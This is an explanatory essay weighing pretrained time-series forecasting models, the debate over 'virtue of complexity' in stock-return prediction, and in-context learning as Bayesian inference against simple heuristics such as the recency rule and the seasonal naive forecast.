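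The other benchmark, fev-bench, has 100 tasks and measures skill, the percentage by which a method reduces the seasonal naive forecast's error. On a shorter version of the benchmark, *fev-bench* (2025) reports a skill of 40.4% for point forecasts and 51.1% for probability forecasts for Chronos-2. TimesFM-2.5 scored 32.3% and 44.0%, and AutoARIMA 21.3% and 31.4%. AutoARIMA therefore beat the seasonal naive forecast on these series, although it lost to it on GIFT-Eval's point score. How classical methods compare with the seasonal naive forecast depends on which series a benchmark contains, but the pretrained models beat both on the two benchmarks.

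Newer models have since scored higher. *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) compared 29 methods on the full fev-bench and found TimesFM-3, two variants of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0 in the top five places.

The number of parameters seems to matter much less than the pretraining. Timer-S1, with 8.3 billion parameters, has a point error of 0.69 on GIFT-Eval. TTM-R3, with about one million, has an error of 0.724 without any further training. Timer-S1's error is about 5% lower, with roughly eight thousand times as many parameters.

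Researchers disagree about whether training a model further on the target data is worthwhile. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) found that it consistently improved accuracy. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025) found that the further-trained models were not consistently much better than small models built for the task, and that zero-shot accuracy depended heavily on which fields the pretraining had covered. The findings are compatible, since further training can improve a model without making it better than a small model built for the task.

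### How the answers leak into the training data

All these scores come from historical data, and the billions of observations used to pretrain a model may include some of the answers. The simplest kind of leakage occurs when a test series is in the training data. For the shorter version of its benchmark, *fev-bench* reports that Moirai-2.0 had trained on data from 30% of the tasks and TimesFM-2.5 on data from 5%, while Chronos-2 and TiRex had trained on none. Le Naour and colleagues left Moirai-2.0 and TimesFM-2.5 out of their own comparison on fev-bench because of leakage.

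Leakage at these rates could change a ranking. Suppose a model's error is 0.75 times the seasonal naive forecast's on tasks it has not trained on, and 0.5 times on tasks it has. Its overall score would be 0.73 with 5% leakage and 0.66 with 30%. The top three models in the GIFT-Eval table are only 0.03 apart.

Direct leakage does not explain the general lead over classical methods, though. With no reported leakage, Chronos-2 had the highest skill on the shorter fev-bench, well ahead of Moirai-2.0. The reported leakage rates are only as accurate as developers' accounts of their training data, which are often incomplete.

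A subtler kind of leakage comes from correlated series. *TS-ARENA* (2026) gives the example of a city's bus and metro. If a model trains on bus passenger counts and a benchmark tests it on metro counts from the same period, no test value has leaked, yet the model has learned from what happened to the city's travelers. Suppose the period includes March 2020. The bus data show that ridership collapsed after an ordinary-looking winter, and a model trained on them might expect the same of the metro. A forecaster working at the time could not have known this from passenger counts. (Most of these models receive values without dates, so they would have to recognize the weeks before the collapse by their shape.)

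This is the more serious problem for the stable-world principle. A shock such as a lockdown or a jump in energy prices affects thousands of series at once, so a model can learn the most from related series about the changes that should be unforeseeable. A model that had only memorized the shock would appear to forecast well in an unstable world.

### Forecasting data that did not exist yet

TS-Arena avoids both kinds of leakage by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. At the start of each round, it gives every model the latest 1,000 values of a series. Forecasts are due before the next value arrives, which leaves 14 minutes for quarter-hourly data. The platform covers 186 series on electricity prices, consumption and generation, mainly from Germany, Finland and the United States. Models forecast either one day ahead in quarter-hourly steps or three days ahead in hourly steps.

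The first published results come from a replay of 2025 rather than from live rounds. The replay included each model only from its release date onward. This prevents testing a model on data it trained on nearly as well as live rounds do, since a model cannot have trained on data from after its release.

The fairest comparison uses Chronos-Bolt, a model from November 2024 that took part in almost all of the more than 5,000 rounds. Its largest version had an average scaled error of 0.723, 26% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's 0.975. The platform also gives methods chess-style ratings, comparing each pair only on rounds that both entered. Chronos-2 came first with 1,289 points, and the seasonal naive forecast had 922. On the usual chess scale, that gap means Chronos-2 would beat the seasonal naive forecast in about nine rounds in ten. However, both versions of VisionTS++, a pretrained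 model that adapts an image model to time series, were rated below the seasonal naive forecast.

So even without leakage, the pretrained models beat simple rules, at least for electricity. But the replay compared them only with very simple baselines, such as repeating or averaging past values, and not with exponential smoothing or AutoARIMA. It also scored only point forecasts.

*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, September 2026) instead tested six models on newly collected data, covering 17 months of Polish electricity demand and two hours of traffic at a Romanian road junction. It also tested them on the daily price of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, but that price has been public for decades, so it may have been in the models' training data.

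| Series and horizon | Best pretrained models | ARIMA | Other simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish demand, 12 hours | 3.9% | 14% | 13% (average of the history) |
| Polish demand, 4 weeks | 6.4% | 19% | Not reported |
| Traffic, 10 seconds | 17% | 22% | 32% (average of the history) |
| S&P 500 fund, 1 day | 0.80% | Not reported | 0.79% (random walk with drift) |

The errors are percentages of the typical level. The Polish result is less impressive than it looks because the study did not include a seasonal naive forecast, such as "same hour last week", which would have been much harder to beat. Electricity demand rises every morning and falls every night, a pattern that a long-run average ignores and a basic ARIMA model largely ignores. When forecasting the fund one day ahead, the pretrained models only matched a random walk with drift, which is close to the recency heuristic.

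The study also checked whether ranges that should contain 80% of outcomes did so. On the traffic data, TimesFM's ranges contained very close to 80% of outcomes ten seconds ahead, but only about 7% half an hour ahead. Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed within 6 percentage points of the target throughout. The half-hour result is tentative because the two-hour recording allowed only two such tests under the study's rules. Still, a model's central forecast can be good while its range is far too narrow, which is dangerous for anyone who uses the range to plan for bad outcomes.

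### Simple patterns that the models get wrong

Averages over many tasks can hide failures on easy ones. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built SimpleTimeBench, a set of 28 artificial patterns such as straight lines, waves and pure noise. The ideal forecast is known for every pattern. They tested Chronos-2, Toto and Moirai by giving each model 208 values and having it forecast the next 48.

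Chronos-2 extended straight lines almost perfectly, but all three models underestimated exponential growth. The true path rose nearly twice as much as Chronos-2 predicted. Its error was still 63% lower than that of repeating the last value, a rule that Castle said could not cope with exponential growth. The models' forecasts were also biased toward the past average. On trends and waves, an unbiased forecast would fall between the historical average and the true value half the time. Chronos-2's forecasts did so 69% of the time, and Moirai's did so 80% of the time.

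The researchers suspected that the scaling step might compress exponential curves too much for the model to forecast them. They tested this by training Chronos-2 further on exponential series alone. Its errors on those series fell by more than half, so scaling doesn't make the task impossible. The pretraining data are a more likely cause. Real growth usually levels off, as it does in epidemics, and a model that has learned this pattern will forecast too little growth for a curve that never levels off. Such forecasts may be sensible in practice, but they count as errors in this test.

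The failure with leading indicators is harder to excuse, because each model received a second series that showed the target's values 48 steps early. Copying that series would have produced a perfect forecast. On random walks, the second series reduced Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of repeating the last value. Chronos-2 was nearly perfect when the same values were explicitly marked as future information, so it could use them but had failed to detect the time lag.

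The same thing happened on the Delaware River, where water levels at one gauge follow those at another, 100 miles away, by about 14 hours. Adding the other gauge's readings reduced the error of a linear model with 840 parameters, trained on the river, by 24%. It reduced Chronos-2's error by only 6%, but Chronos-2 had started out more accurate, so the two models ended up almost equally accurate.

Further training on examples with leading indicators helped Chronos-2 use them, but training on all 28 patterns together brought only small gains. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect a limit in the model's design, though they say longer or different training might fix it. The weakness with leading indicators matters more to the café owner than the one with exponential growth. The number of people moving into the office block next door is a leading indicator, and a model that doesn't use it can adjust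 its forecast only after sales change.

Gaps in the history also make forecasts less accurate. Le Naour and colleagues deleted part of each history in fev-bench. With 30% missing, Chronos-2's error rose by a third, and with 70% missing, Chronos-2 was slightly less accurate than a seasonal naive forecast made from the full history.

### Known patterns or faster adaptation?

Pretrained models could beat simple rules because they have learned typical daily and weekly cycles, or because they adjust faster when something changes. Only faster adjustment would count against the claim that complex algorithms lose their advantage in an unstable world.

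Honda's method, FLAIR, helps to measure the first. It treats an hourly series as a daily shape multiplied by a daily level. The shape is the average of the last two days' profiles, and a small regression forecasts the level. The method needs 28 numbers for an hourly series and no pretraining. Its GIFT-Eval scores are 0.838 for point error and 0.587 for probability error, which is about 54% of Chronos-2's improvement over the seasonal naive forecast on points and 80% on probabilities. Honda also tried eight more elaborate ways to estimate the shape, and none was significantly better than the two-day average. Gigerenzer could cite the two-day average as a simple rule with a short memory that performs about as well as more complex ones.

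The TabPFN and TS-Arena results support the same conclusion. TabPFN-3.5 came sixth on fev-bench although it is a general model for tables and had no extra training on time series. A wrapper gives it calendar and seasonal features, which are apparently enough for it to beat most dedicated forecasters. In TS-Arena, pretrained models did best on electricity consumption, which follows people's routines, and worst on generation.

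But cycles don't fully explain how well pretrained models forecast. Honda sorted the GIFT-Eval tasks by how closely each series kept to a fixed shape, and compared FLAIR with Chronos-Bolt. FLAIR won 62% of the tasks on the most regular series, but only 12% to 22% in the other groups. If pretrained models captured only cycles, Chronos-Bolt should have done best against FLAIR on the most regular series, but it did worst there. Pretrained models must also capture something about irregular series. That need not be adaptation to breaks, since a shape can vary from day to day because of weekends or the weather.

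None of these tests scores the days just after a break separately, so the evidence on adaptation is indirect. The strongest evidence comes from SimpleTimeBench's random walks, in which the level never settles and the last value is the best possible forecast. Chronos-2's error was within 2% of the recency heuristic's. In effect, it inferred from the history that the old level no longer mattered, without anyone choosing that rule for it. However, a random walk moves at every step, so the history already contains many changes in level.

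A sudden jump after a long calm is harder to forecast. The café's sales have stayed around 52 for months and yesterday they were 70, which could mean a new office block or a single coach party. The sales alone can't distinguish the two, but a pretrained model might have learned how often such jumps last. If 30% of them do, its median forecast for today should be about 55, and its 90th percentile should rise to about 73. If sales are high again today and 90% of two-day jumps last, the median for tomorrow should be about 69. The recency heuristic forecasts 70 after the first day, which is far too high if the jump was a coach party. The pretrained model would do better on average over many cafés, provided its training data had the right mix of lasting and temporary jumps. If it stays too close to the old average, as it did on trends and waves, its forecasts will be too low for days after a lasting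 jump.

Chen and Wang consider the treatment of nonstationarity a weak point of current models, because scaling each history adjusts for a changed level without representing the change. They warn that in finance the advantage of pretraining may disappear. TS-Arena could provide a harder test, but its organizers have so far left out electricity generated from coal and gas. Coal and gas plants often produce nothing for long periods and then start up suddenly, depending on demand and the weather. The organizers plan to bring these data back once the platform can supply outside information as well as past values.

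## Predicting stock returns with more parameters than data

The M6 results did little to challenge Gigerenzer's view, but the financial economists Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about markets. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, they argue that forecasts of the American stock market become more valuable as a model gains parameters, even when these outnumber its observations a thousand to one. They write that an analyst "should always use the largest approximating model that she can compute". The *Journal of Finance* published the paper in 2024, and economists are still arguing about it.

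The variance argument implies that this approach should fail. The café owner could not estimate even one average well from four days of sales, and Kelly and colleagues estimate up to 12,000 coefficients from 12 monthly returns. If their reading of the results is right, scarce data and a changing world are both weak reasons to prefer a simple rule.

### Twelve months of data and 12,000 features

The model forecasts the monthly excess return of the American stock market, which is its return minus the interest on safe government bills. It uses 15 predictors that are standard in finance research, including the dividend–price ratio, inflation, several interest rates and the market's return in the previous month. The data run from 1926 to 2020. Each month the procedure is as follows:

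1. Mix. The program draws 15 random numbers, multiplies each predictor by one of them and adds up the results to get a single number, *m*.
2. Transform. It calculates sin(2*m*) and cos(2*m*), a pair of random Fourier features. If *m* is 0.3, the features are 0.56 and 0.83. With 6,000 sets of random numbers, the program turns 15 predictors into 12,000 features.
3. Fit. It regresses the last 12 monthly returns on the features from the month before each return. The method is ridge regression, which minimizes Σ(return − forecast)² + *z* × Σ(coefficient)². The penalty *z* discourages large coefficients.
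4. Bet. The forecast for the next month sets the size of the investment in the market. A forecast twice as high means twice the position, and a negative forecast means betting on a fall.

The window then moves forward by a month and the fitting starts again. Because the features depend on random numbers, Kelly and colleagues repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times and average the performance.

The main measure of the strategy's performance is its Sharpe ratio, the average excess return divided by its standard deviation. A strategy that earns 6% a year more than safe bills, with a standard deviation of 15%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4. Some of that excess return may come from owning shares while the market rises. The information ratio is therefore calculated only from the part of the return that the strategy's exposure to the market doesn't explain, by dividing that part's average by its standard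 deviation.

| Training window | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio | *t*-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.47 | About 0.3 | 2.6 to 2.9 |
| 60 months | 0.42 | About 0.25 | Above 2 |
| 120 months | 0.41 | About 0.25 | Above 2 |

A *t*-statistic above 2 usually counts as significant. The strategy also reduced its position before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period, and Kelly and colleagues believe the model learned to do this. *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere* (2022) extends their claim to every asset class they studied, including cases with fewer than twenty observations.

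The results look much worse when measured by squared error. Most versions of the model would have had a larger error than simply forecasting zero every month. An investor can still make money from such forecasts if they are too large but tend to have the right sign. Suppose the market returns 1% and the model forecasts 5%. The model's error is four times that of a zero forecast, but an investor who bought shares still gained.

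### How error can fall after a perfect fit

The underlying effect is double descent. As a model gains parameters, its error on new data falls, then rises steeply as the parameter count approaches the number of observations, and then falls again. At the peak, only one set of coefficients fits the data exactly, and it may contain very large values. Beyond the peak, many sets fit exactly, and ridge regression with a tiny penalty gives the set with the smallest coefficients.

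Suppose a model is fitted to one month of data, in which the market returned 3% and a single feature had the value 0.1. A perfect fit requires a coefficient of 30, so if the feature is 0.8 next month, the forecast is an implausible 24%. If the model also includes a second feature, which had the value 1 in the first month, the smallest pair of coefficients that fits perfectly is about 0.3 and 3. If the two features are 0.8 and 0.9 next month, the forecast is 2.9%.

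In Kelly and colleagues' theory, and roughly in their data, the average return of the strategy without a penalty stops rising once the parameters outnumber the observations. After that, the Sharpe ratio rises only because volatility keeps falling. Kelly and colleagues also prove that, under some conditions on the features, the Sharpe ratio always rises with the number of features if the best penalty is used. Real models leave out part of the truth, and extra features help them approximate it. However, the proof assumes that the relationship between the features and returns stays the same, and Gigerenzer doubts that this holds in markets.

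### A weighted sum of twelve returns

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, accepts that complexity can help in principle but argues that it did not produce these profits. He is an economist at the University of Chicago, and Kelly and colleagues thank him as the editor of their paper. He focuses on the most striking case, which uses 12 months of data, 12,000 features and almost no penalty.

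He first shows algebraically that when a regression has more features than months and fits the data perfectly, its forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in the training window. The weight on each return depends on how closely that month's features resemble the current ones. With a 12-month window, the forecast is therefore a weighted sum of 12 past returns, however many coefficients the model has.

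Random Fourier features make the resemblance easy to calculate. With thousands of them, the similarity between two months settles at

similarity = exp(−γ²*d*²/2)

where *d* is the distance between the 15 original predictors in those months and γ is the multiplier inside the sine and cosine. Kelly and colleagues set γ to 2, but 1 keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose three past months are at distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 from the present. Their similarities are 0.88, 0.61 and 0.14. If the returns that went with them were 2%, 1% and −3%, a plain sum would be zero, but the weighted sum is about 2. (The full formula also adjusts for past months that resemble each other.)

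With decades of data, this would be a sensible way to forecast. The model could match the present to earlier periods with similar dividends and interest rates, and use the returns that followed. But most of the predictors change slowly, so in a 12-month window the closest match is usually last month. The model therefore puts most weight on the latest returns and tends to buy after the market has risen, which investors call a momentum strategy.

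The model invests less when markets are volatile, whatever has happened to returns. If the predictors swing twice as widely, the three distances become 1, 2 and 4, the similarities drop to 0.61, 0.14 and almost zero, and the weighted sum falls by about a third. In Nagel's view, this response to volatility is why the model seemed to sell before recessions.

One step in the argument is empirical. Kelly and colleagues divide each feature by its standard deviation within the window, so the similarity formula no longer holds exactly. Nagel found that a slightly adjusted formula still approximates the model. The weights it gives to the latest return have a correlation of 0.99 with the model's weights, and its forecasts have a correlation of 0.93 with the model's forecasts.

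He then replaced the model with a rule that uses no regression. It weights last month's return by 12/78, the month before by 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the sum by the recent variance of the predictors to set the position.

### Reversing the market and scrambling the predictors

Nagel compared the two methods on the real data and on two altered versions. In the first, he added an artificial component to returns so that falls tended to follow rises. In the second, he randomly flipped the signs of each predictor's unexpected monthly changes. This preserves how slowly and how widely the predictors move but destroys most of their information about returns.

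| Data | Complex model: information ratio (*t*) | Momentum rule: information ratio (*t*) |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.255 (2.4) | 0.388 (3.7) |
| Returns that reverse | −0.193 (−1.8) | −0.432 (−4.1) |
| Scrambled predictors | 0.228 (2.2) | 0.388 (3.7) |

On the real data, the simple rule did at least as well as the complex model. After Nagel allowed for the rule's returns, the model's advantage over the market shrank by about two-thirds and was no longer significant. (His figure of 0.255 for the model is a little below the original because he did not divide returns by their recent volatility, a step that can create some spurious predictability. With that step, he reproduced the original result exactly.) The rule's higher score should be discounted somewhat, because Nagel designed the rule after seeing how the model behaved, and an investor in 1930 might not have thought of it. Both methods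 had also made almost all their gains by the 1970s.

The scrambled predictors are the most telling test. A model that had learned how dividends and interest rates predict returns should have done much worse without that information, but this model's information ratio barely fell. Kelly and Malamud (2025) replied to the early critics in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*. According to Nagel, they ran a placebo test in which artificial predictors did not reproduce the profits. Nagel points out that those predictors had constant volatility, which removes the volatility timing along with the information. His test keeps the volatility timing, but it cannot rule out that volatility itself predicts returns and that the model learned this, although 12 months is a very short time to learn it in.

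The test with reversed returns is more dramatic. The model kept buying after rises and lost money, whereas a model that had learned nothing should have broken even. But the evidence is statistically weaker, because the loss falls just short of the usual standard of significance.

Nagel also calculated how much anyone could learn from only 12 months of data. Suppose the true relationship involves all 12,000 features, the analyst knows which ones they are, and returns contain no noise. The squared monthly Sharpe ratio is then roughly the number of months divided by the number of features, or 12/12,000 = 0.001. That makes the annual Sharpe ratio about 0.1, or under 0.02 with realistic noise, compared with the strategy's reported advantage of around 0.3.

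This calculation assumes that the features are uncorrelated and that the signal is spread evenly among them. That is not true of 12,000 transformations of 15 predictors, so a defender could say that far fewer directions matter in practice. But Nagel argues that slow-moving predictors make the problem worse, because 12 nearly identical months contain less information than 12 different ones.

### The other critics and the reply

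Several other objections concern the finding that performance improves with the number of features. Jonathan Berk complained that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 random versions of the model, so no investor could have earned them. When Daniel Buncic averaged the versions' forecasts before measuring performance, the improvement with complexity disappeared. Kelly and Malamud answer that averaging many small models in effect creates a large one. A thousand models with two features each use 2,000 features between them, so Buncic's "simple" models were no longer simple once averaged. That seems a fair reply, and it doesn't affect Nagel's argument, because with 12,000 features the random versions hardly differ.

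A second objection from Buncic, which Guo and co-authors also raise, seems more damaging. The original regression has no constant term, so it cannot directly forecast that the market will rise by its usual amount. According to the summary of these results in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (Coqueret and Laguerre, 2026), adding a constant reverses the pattern, so that performance falls with complexity, and small models reach much higher Sharpe ratios than Kelly and colleagues reported for their largest. If so, the simple models at the left of the original curve did badly partly because they lacked a constant, which most analysts would have included.

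Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi argue that adding predictors helps less when they are measured with error, because each one adds its own noise. Hasan Fallahgoul derives bounds on what any method could learn and concludes that none could learn a complex relationship from samples this small.

Kelly and Malamud write that the challenges have "little bearing on the theoretical arguments or empirical findings". Nagel agrees as far as the theorem goes. He called the apparent virtue of complexity "an illusion" in a June 2025 draft, but by August he was saying that a complex model will often beat a sparse one that leaves out relevant predictors. He also reproduced the returns, so the disagreement is over where they came from. The forecast is mathematically a weighted sum of 12 returns, and there is strong empirical evidence that it resembles momentum. It is still an open question whether large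 models time the market better than small ones once both have a constant and a suitable penalty.

A related study of individual stocks by Didisheim, Ke, Kelly and Malamud offers better evidence for learning. Their random-feature model had a much higher Sharpe ratio with 360 months of data than with 12, which Nagel reads as a sign that it found real patterns. In the market-timing study, by contrast, the shortest window did best, as one might expect if the profits came from momentum. A model of many stocks can also learn from all of them at once, as the M5 winner's models learned from thousands of Walmart products.

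### When the relationships drift

Nagel's critique would apply even in a world that never changed, because 12 months would still be too few. Coqueret and Laguerre study what happens when the link between predictors and returns changes after the model has been fitted, which they call posterior drift. Let *c* be the number of parameters per observation. For a model with *c* above 1, uncorrelated features and no penalty, and leaving out noise and missing variables, their formula for the expected squared error reduces to

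error = *D*/*c* + (1 − 1/*c*) × *S*

Here *S* is the strength of the new relationship, the sum of its squared coefficients, and *D* is the sum of the squared changes in the coefficients. Always forecasting zero gives an error of *S*. With *S* equal to 1, *D* is 0 if nothing changes and 4 if every coefficient flips its sign:

| Parameters per observation | Error if nothing changes | Error if every coefficient flips |
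|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.003 |

Under these assumptions, a model with 1,000 parameters per observation is almost unaffected by change, but only because it has learned very little. Its forecasts are so close to zero that it hardly matters whether the old relationship still holds. The model with two parameters per observation has learned something, so its performance drops sharply when the relationship reverses.

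Coqueret and Laguerre also reran the market-timing strategy over separate 15-year periods, a plausible horizon for an ordinary investor. It returned about 7% a month in 2005–2019 and 0.5% in 1975–1989, compared with 4% over the full sample. The size of these returns depends on how the forecast translates into a position, so the contrast between periods is more informative. The strong recent period appears to conflict with Nagel's finding that the gains had mostly ended by the 1970s, probably because he excludes what the strategy earned through general market exposure, which was mostly positive. Raising γ made the results steadier but pushed the average return toward zero. This fits the similarity formula, in which a higher γ lowers every past month's similarity to the present.

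Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, finds that ridge regression on random features can beat a forecast of zero when the penalty is above a certain threshold and the signal is strong enough relative to the noise. Below that threshold, no signal is strong enough. Above it, weaker signals need heavier penalties, and drift raises the signal strength required. Laguerre also finds that when the signal weakens after training, the damage is worse for models with more random features.

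This need not contradict the table above, because the set-ups differ. In the simple formula, extra features dilute what the model can learn about each one. In Laguerre's model, the extra features are further transformations of the same predictors, and the model always includes a penalty. How well a large model withstands change seems to depend on what its extra parameters do and how strongly the penalty constrains them.

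Laguerre used the theory to choose a minimum penalty that guards against a fall in the signal, and reports that the resulting portfolios did substantially better than a short-term reversal strategy. This makes a more promising case for a complex method in an unstable market than the original did, because the analyst prepares for change in advance. But the result is very new, and a reversal strategy is a weak benchmark if momentum rules did well in the same market.

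### Twelve thousand parameters or twelve

Nagel's version of the model needs no coefficients on features. It weights the returns from the 12 months based on how similar those months are to the present and to each other. Before Kelly and colleagues' rescaling step, its forecasts are practically the same as those of the regression with 12,000 coefficients. The number of parameters therefore depends partly on how the analyst writes the calculation.

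One common alternative is effective degrees of freedom, the sum of how far each fitted value moves when its own observation moves by one unit. A model that fits 12 returns perfectly has 12 effective degrees of freedom, whether it has 12 features or 12,000. Kelly and Malamud likewise distinguish "nominal" from "effective" complexity. But effective degrees of freedom also don't capture that the model with 12 features makes much wilder forecasts than the one with 12,000.

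The weights on past returns show the difference. If the noise in each month is independent, then

variance of the forecast = noise variance × sum of the squared weights

In the example with one month of data, the model with one feature gave the past return a weight of 8, so a 3% return became a 24% forecast. With two features the weight was just under 1, which made the forecast's variance more than sixty times smaller, because variance scales with the square of the weight. The weights in Nagel's momentum rule run from 12/78 down to 1/78, and their squares add up to 0.107. Before the adjustment for volatility, that makes the rule about as steady as a plain average of nine months, whose squared weights add up to 1/9, or 0.111.

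By that standard, the largest model in the study behaves like a fairly simple one with a short memory. Its results are weak evidence that complexity improves predictions in an unstable world. They also give Gigerenzer little support, because a model that mechanically copies a momentum rule doesn't test what a complex method can learn. A fairer test would use decades of data on many stocks for both the complex model and the simple rule, set the complex model's penalty using only past returns, and fix the simple rule before anyone sees the results.

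## How models adapt to change from their context

Kelly and colleagues fixed the length of their model's memory in advance. A neural network can instead learn from its training data how much of the past to use, and vary the amount from one forecast to the next through in-context learning. Researchers can compute the best possible forecast for some simple kinds of change, and networks trained on those kinds come very close to it. Networks do worse on other kinds, sometimes much worse.

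### From predicting sequences to Bayesian inference

Suppose a developer trains a network on millions of sequences of ones and zeros from many different sources, with no labels showing which source produced each sequence. At every position, the network gives a probability for the next digit. Its penalty, known as log loss, is −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the digit that came next. If 30% of the training sequences that begin 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 continue with a 1, then forecasting a 30% chance of a 1 gives the lowest average penalty at that point.

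A Bayesian would reach the same 30% by another route. She would start from how common each source is, use the five digits to work out which sources are now likely, and average their forecasts accordingly. If ξ stands for this Bayesian forecast and ρ for the network's, then

average log loss of ρ − average log loss of ξ = D(ξ‖ρ) ≥ 0

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and is zero only if they are identical. Reducing the loss therefore moves the network toward Bayesian inference, although nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) says that training in effect turns a hard inference problem into a regression problem. The argument assumes that the network can represent the Bayesian answer and that training finds it, and neither is certain.

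*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to language models. Documents usually stick to a subject, so a model that predicts the next word well has to infer what the document is about. A prompt such as "up → down, low → high, small →" resembles a document about opposites, and the model continues it with "big". Xie and colleagues trained networks on artificial documents with this kind of coherence, and the networks learned from examples in a prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to full-size language models.

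In small cases, researchers can directly check whether a transformer's predictions match Bayesian ones. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, trained a transformer on regression problems from two families and calculated the Bayesian forecast for the mixture. The transformer's errors were almost identical to the Bayesian ones, however many examples the prompt contained. In the Bayesian formula, the weight on the right family grows with each example, so the transformer did not need a separate step to decide which family a problem came from.

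### Two zeros after a run of ones

A source that switches without notice is just another source to infer. Suppose it produces a 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on its setting, and changes its setting between one digit and the next with probability 0.05. A forecaster who knows these numbers can keep track of *b*, the probability that the source is at the 0.9 setting. For each new digit she takes two steps:

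1. Allow for a switch. The old *b* becomes 0.95*b* + 0.05(1 − *b*).
2. Apply Bayes' rule. If the new digit is a zero, *b* becomes 0.1*b*/(0.1*b* + 0.9(1 − *b*)). If it is a one, the 0.1 and 0.9 trade places.

After a long run of ones, *b* settles at 0.99. When a zero arrives, step 1 lowers *b* to 0.94 and step 2 lowers it to 0.65. After a second zero, *b* is 0.16. Allowing for one more possible switch, the forecaster puts the chance that the next digit is a 1 at 0.26. After ten ones and two zeros, the overall average still puts that chance at 0.83, while the recency heuristic predicts a zero with certainty.

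Statisticians call this two-step procedure a filter. How far it moves toward the latest digits depends on the numbers she put in:

| Chance of a switch | Chance of a 1 at each setting | Forecast after many ones | After one zero | After two zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

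If switches are very rare, two zeros are probably noise, and the forecast hardly changes. But if the source is very consistent, a single zero is strong evidence of a switch, and the forecast ends up close to the recency heuristic's. Gigerenzer's examples of the car buyer and the worried parent differ in the same way, because car breakdowns are noisy, whereas a crocodile in the river means the river has become dangerous.

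Unlike the forecaster, a network doesn't need to be told the switching rate, because the rate affects how often a 1 follows each sequence of digits in the training data. The network can learn how heavily to weight recent digits by learning to predict the next one.

### Networks trained on hidden switches

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether networks learn this. Each sequence had 256 binary digits, divided into segments at unmarked points. Each segment had its own chance of a 1, drawn at random, with values near 0 and 1 the most common. The researchers used four patterns of switching between segments. In one, called PTW, a new segment starts halfway through the sequence with probability ½, then each half has the same chance of a switch at its own midpoint, and so on.

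They trained a transformer and four kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one digit at a time and carry a memory forward. They trained each kind ten times from different random weights, froze the weights, and measured the log loss on 10,000 new sequences. For two of the patterns, PTW and another called LIN, they could compare the networks with an exact Bayesian predictor. This considers many possible placements of the switches and, within each segment, estimates the chance of a 1 as

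(number of ones + ½) / (number of digits + 1)

Three ones in four digits give 0.7, for example. A third benchmark, an oracle, used the same estimate but also received the switching points.

The best run of each type of network was nearly optimal, except that the simplest recurrent network did slightly worse on PTW. On LIN, every run of every network matched the exact predictor almost perfectly. When the segments all had the same length, the networks learned when each one would end and did as well as the oracle.

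This result counts against the claim that complex methods lose their advantage when the world changes. The networks had many fitted parameters and the source changed abruptly and without warning, yet no rule, simple or complex, could have done noticeably better on average. But Gigerenzer could fairly reply that this was a small world. The number of possible sequences was finite, the law governing the switches never changed, and the test sequences followed the same law as the training sequences. In the terms used earlier, this was an out-of-sample test of forecasting a nonstationary series.

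Genewein and colleagues also came closer to testing out of population. In one test, they gave networks trained on the PTW pattern segments of random length. The networks did slightly better than the exact PTW predictor, which was no longer optimal. But those that had imitated it best seemed to do worst, so learning one law of switching very precisely was a disadvantage once the law changed. In another test, on sequences of up to 4,096 digits, sixteen times the training length, accuracy declined without collapsing. The networks also lack the guarantees that mathematicians have proved for many exact algorithms.

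### New tasks and new kinds of task

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested how varied training must be before a network can handle tasks it wasn't trained on. They trained transformers on a fixed list of linear regression tasks, each with its own eight coefficients. The network had to predict outputs from at most 16 examples.

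With a short list of training tasks, the network treated every new task as a blend of the old ones. A version with one coefficient shows why this fails. Suppose the list contains only the slopes 1 and 3, and the new task has a slope of 5. A Bayesian who is sure the list is complete settles on 3, the closer slope, and a hundred more examples won't change that estimate. Ridge regression, which allows any slope, estimates 4 after one example (an input of 1 and an output of 5, using the study's noise level) and 4.9 after sixteen. This illustrates Gigerenzer's objection to Bayesian methods, because the Bayesian calculates correctly from a list that omits the true slope.

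Once the list of training tasks passed a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, the transformers began to solve new tasks about as well as ridge regression. More training on the same tasks made the network more dependent on its list below that threshold, but brought it closer to ridge regression above it. Raventós and colleagues point out that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot explain the transformers' performance on new tasks, because a perfect Bayesian with the same list would have done worse.

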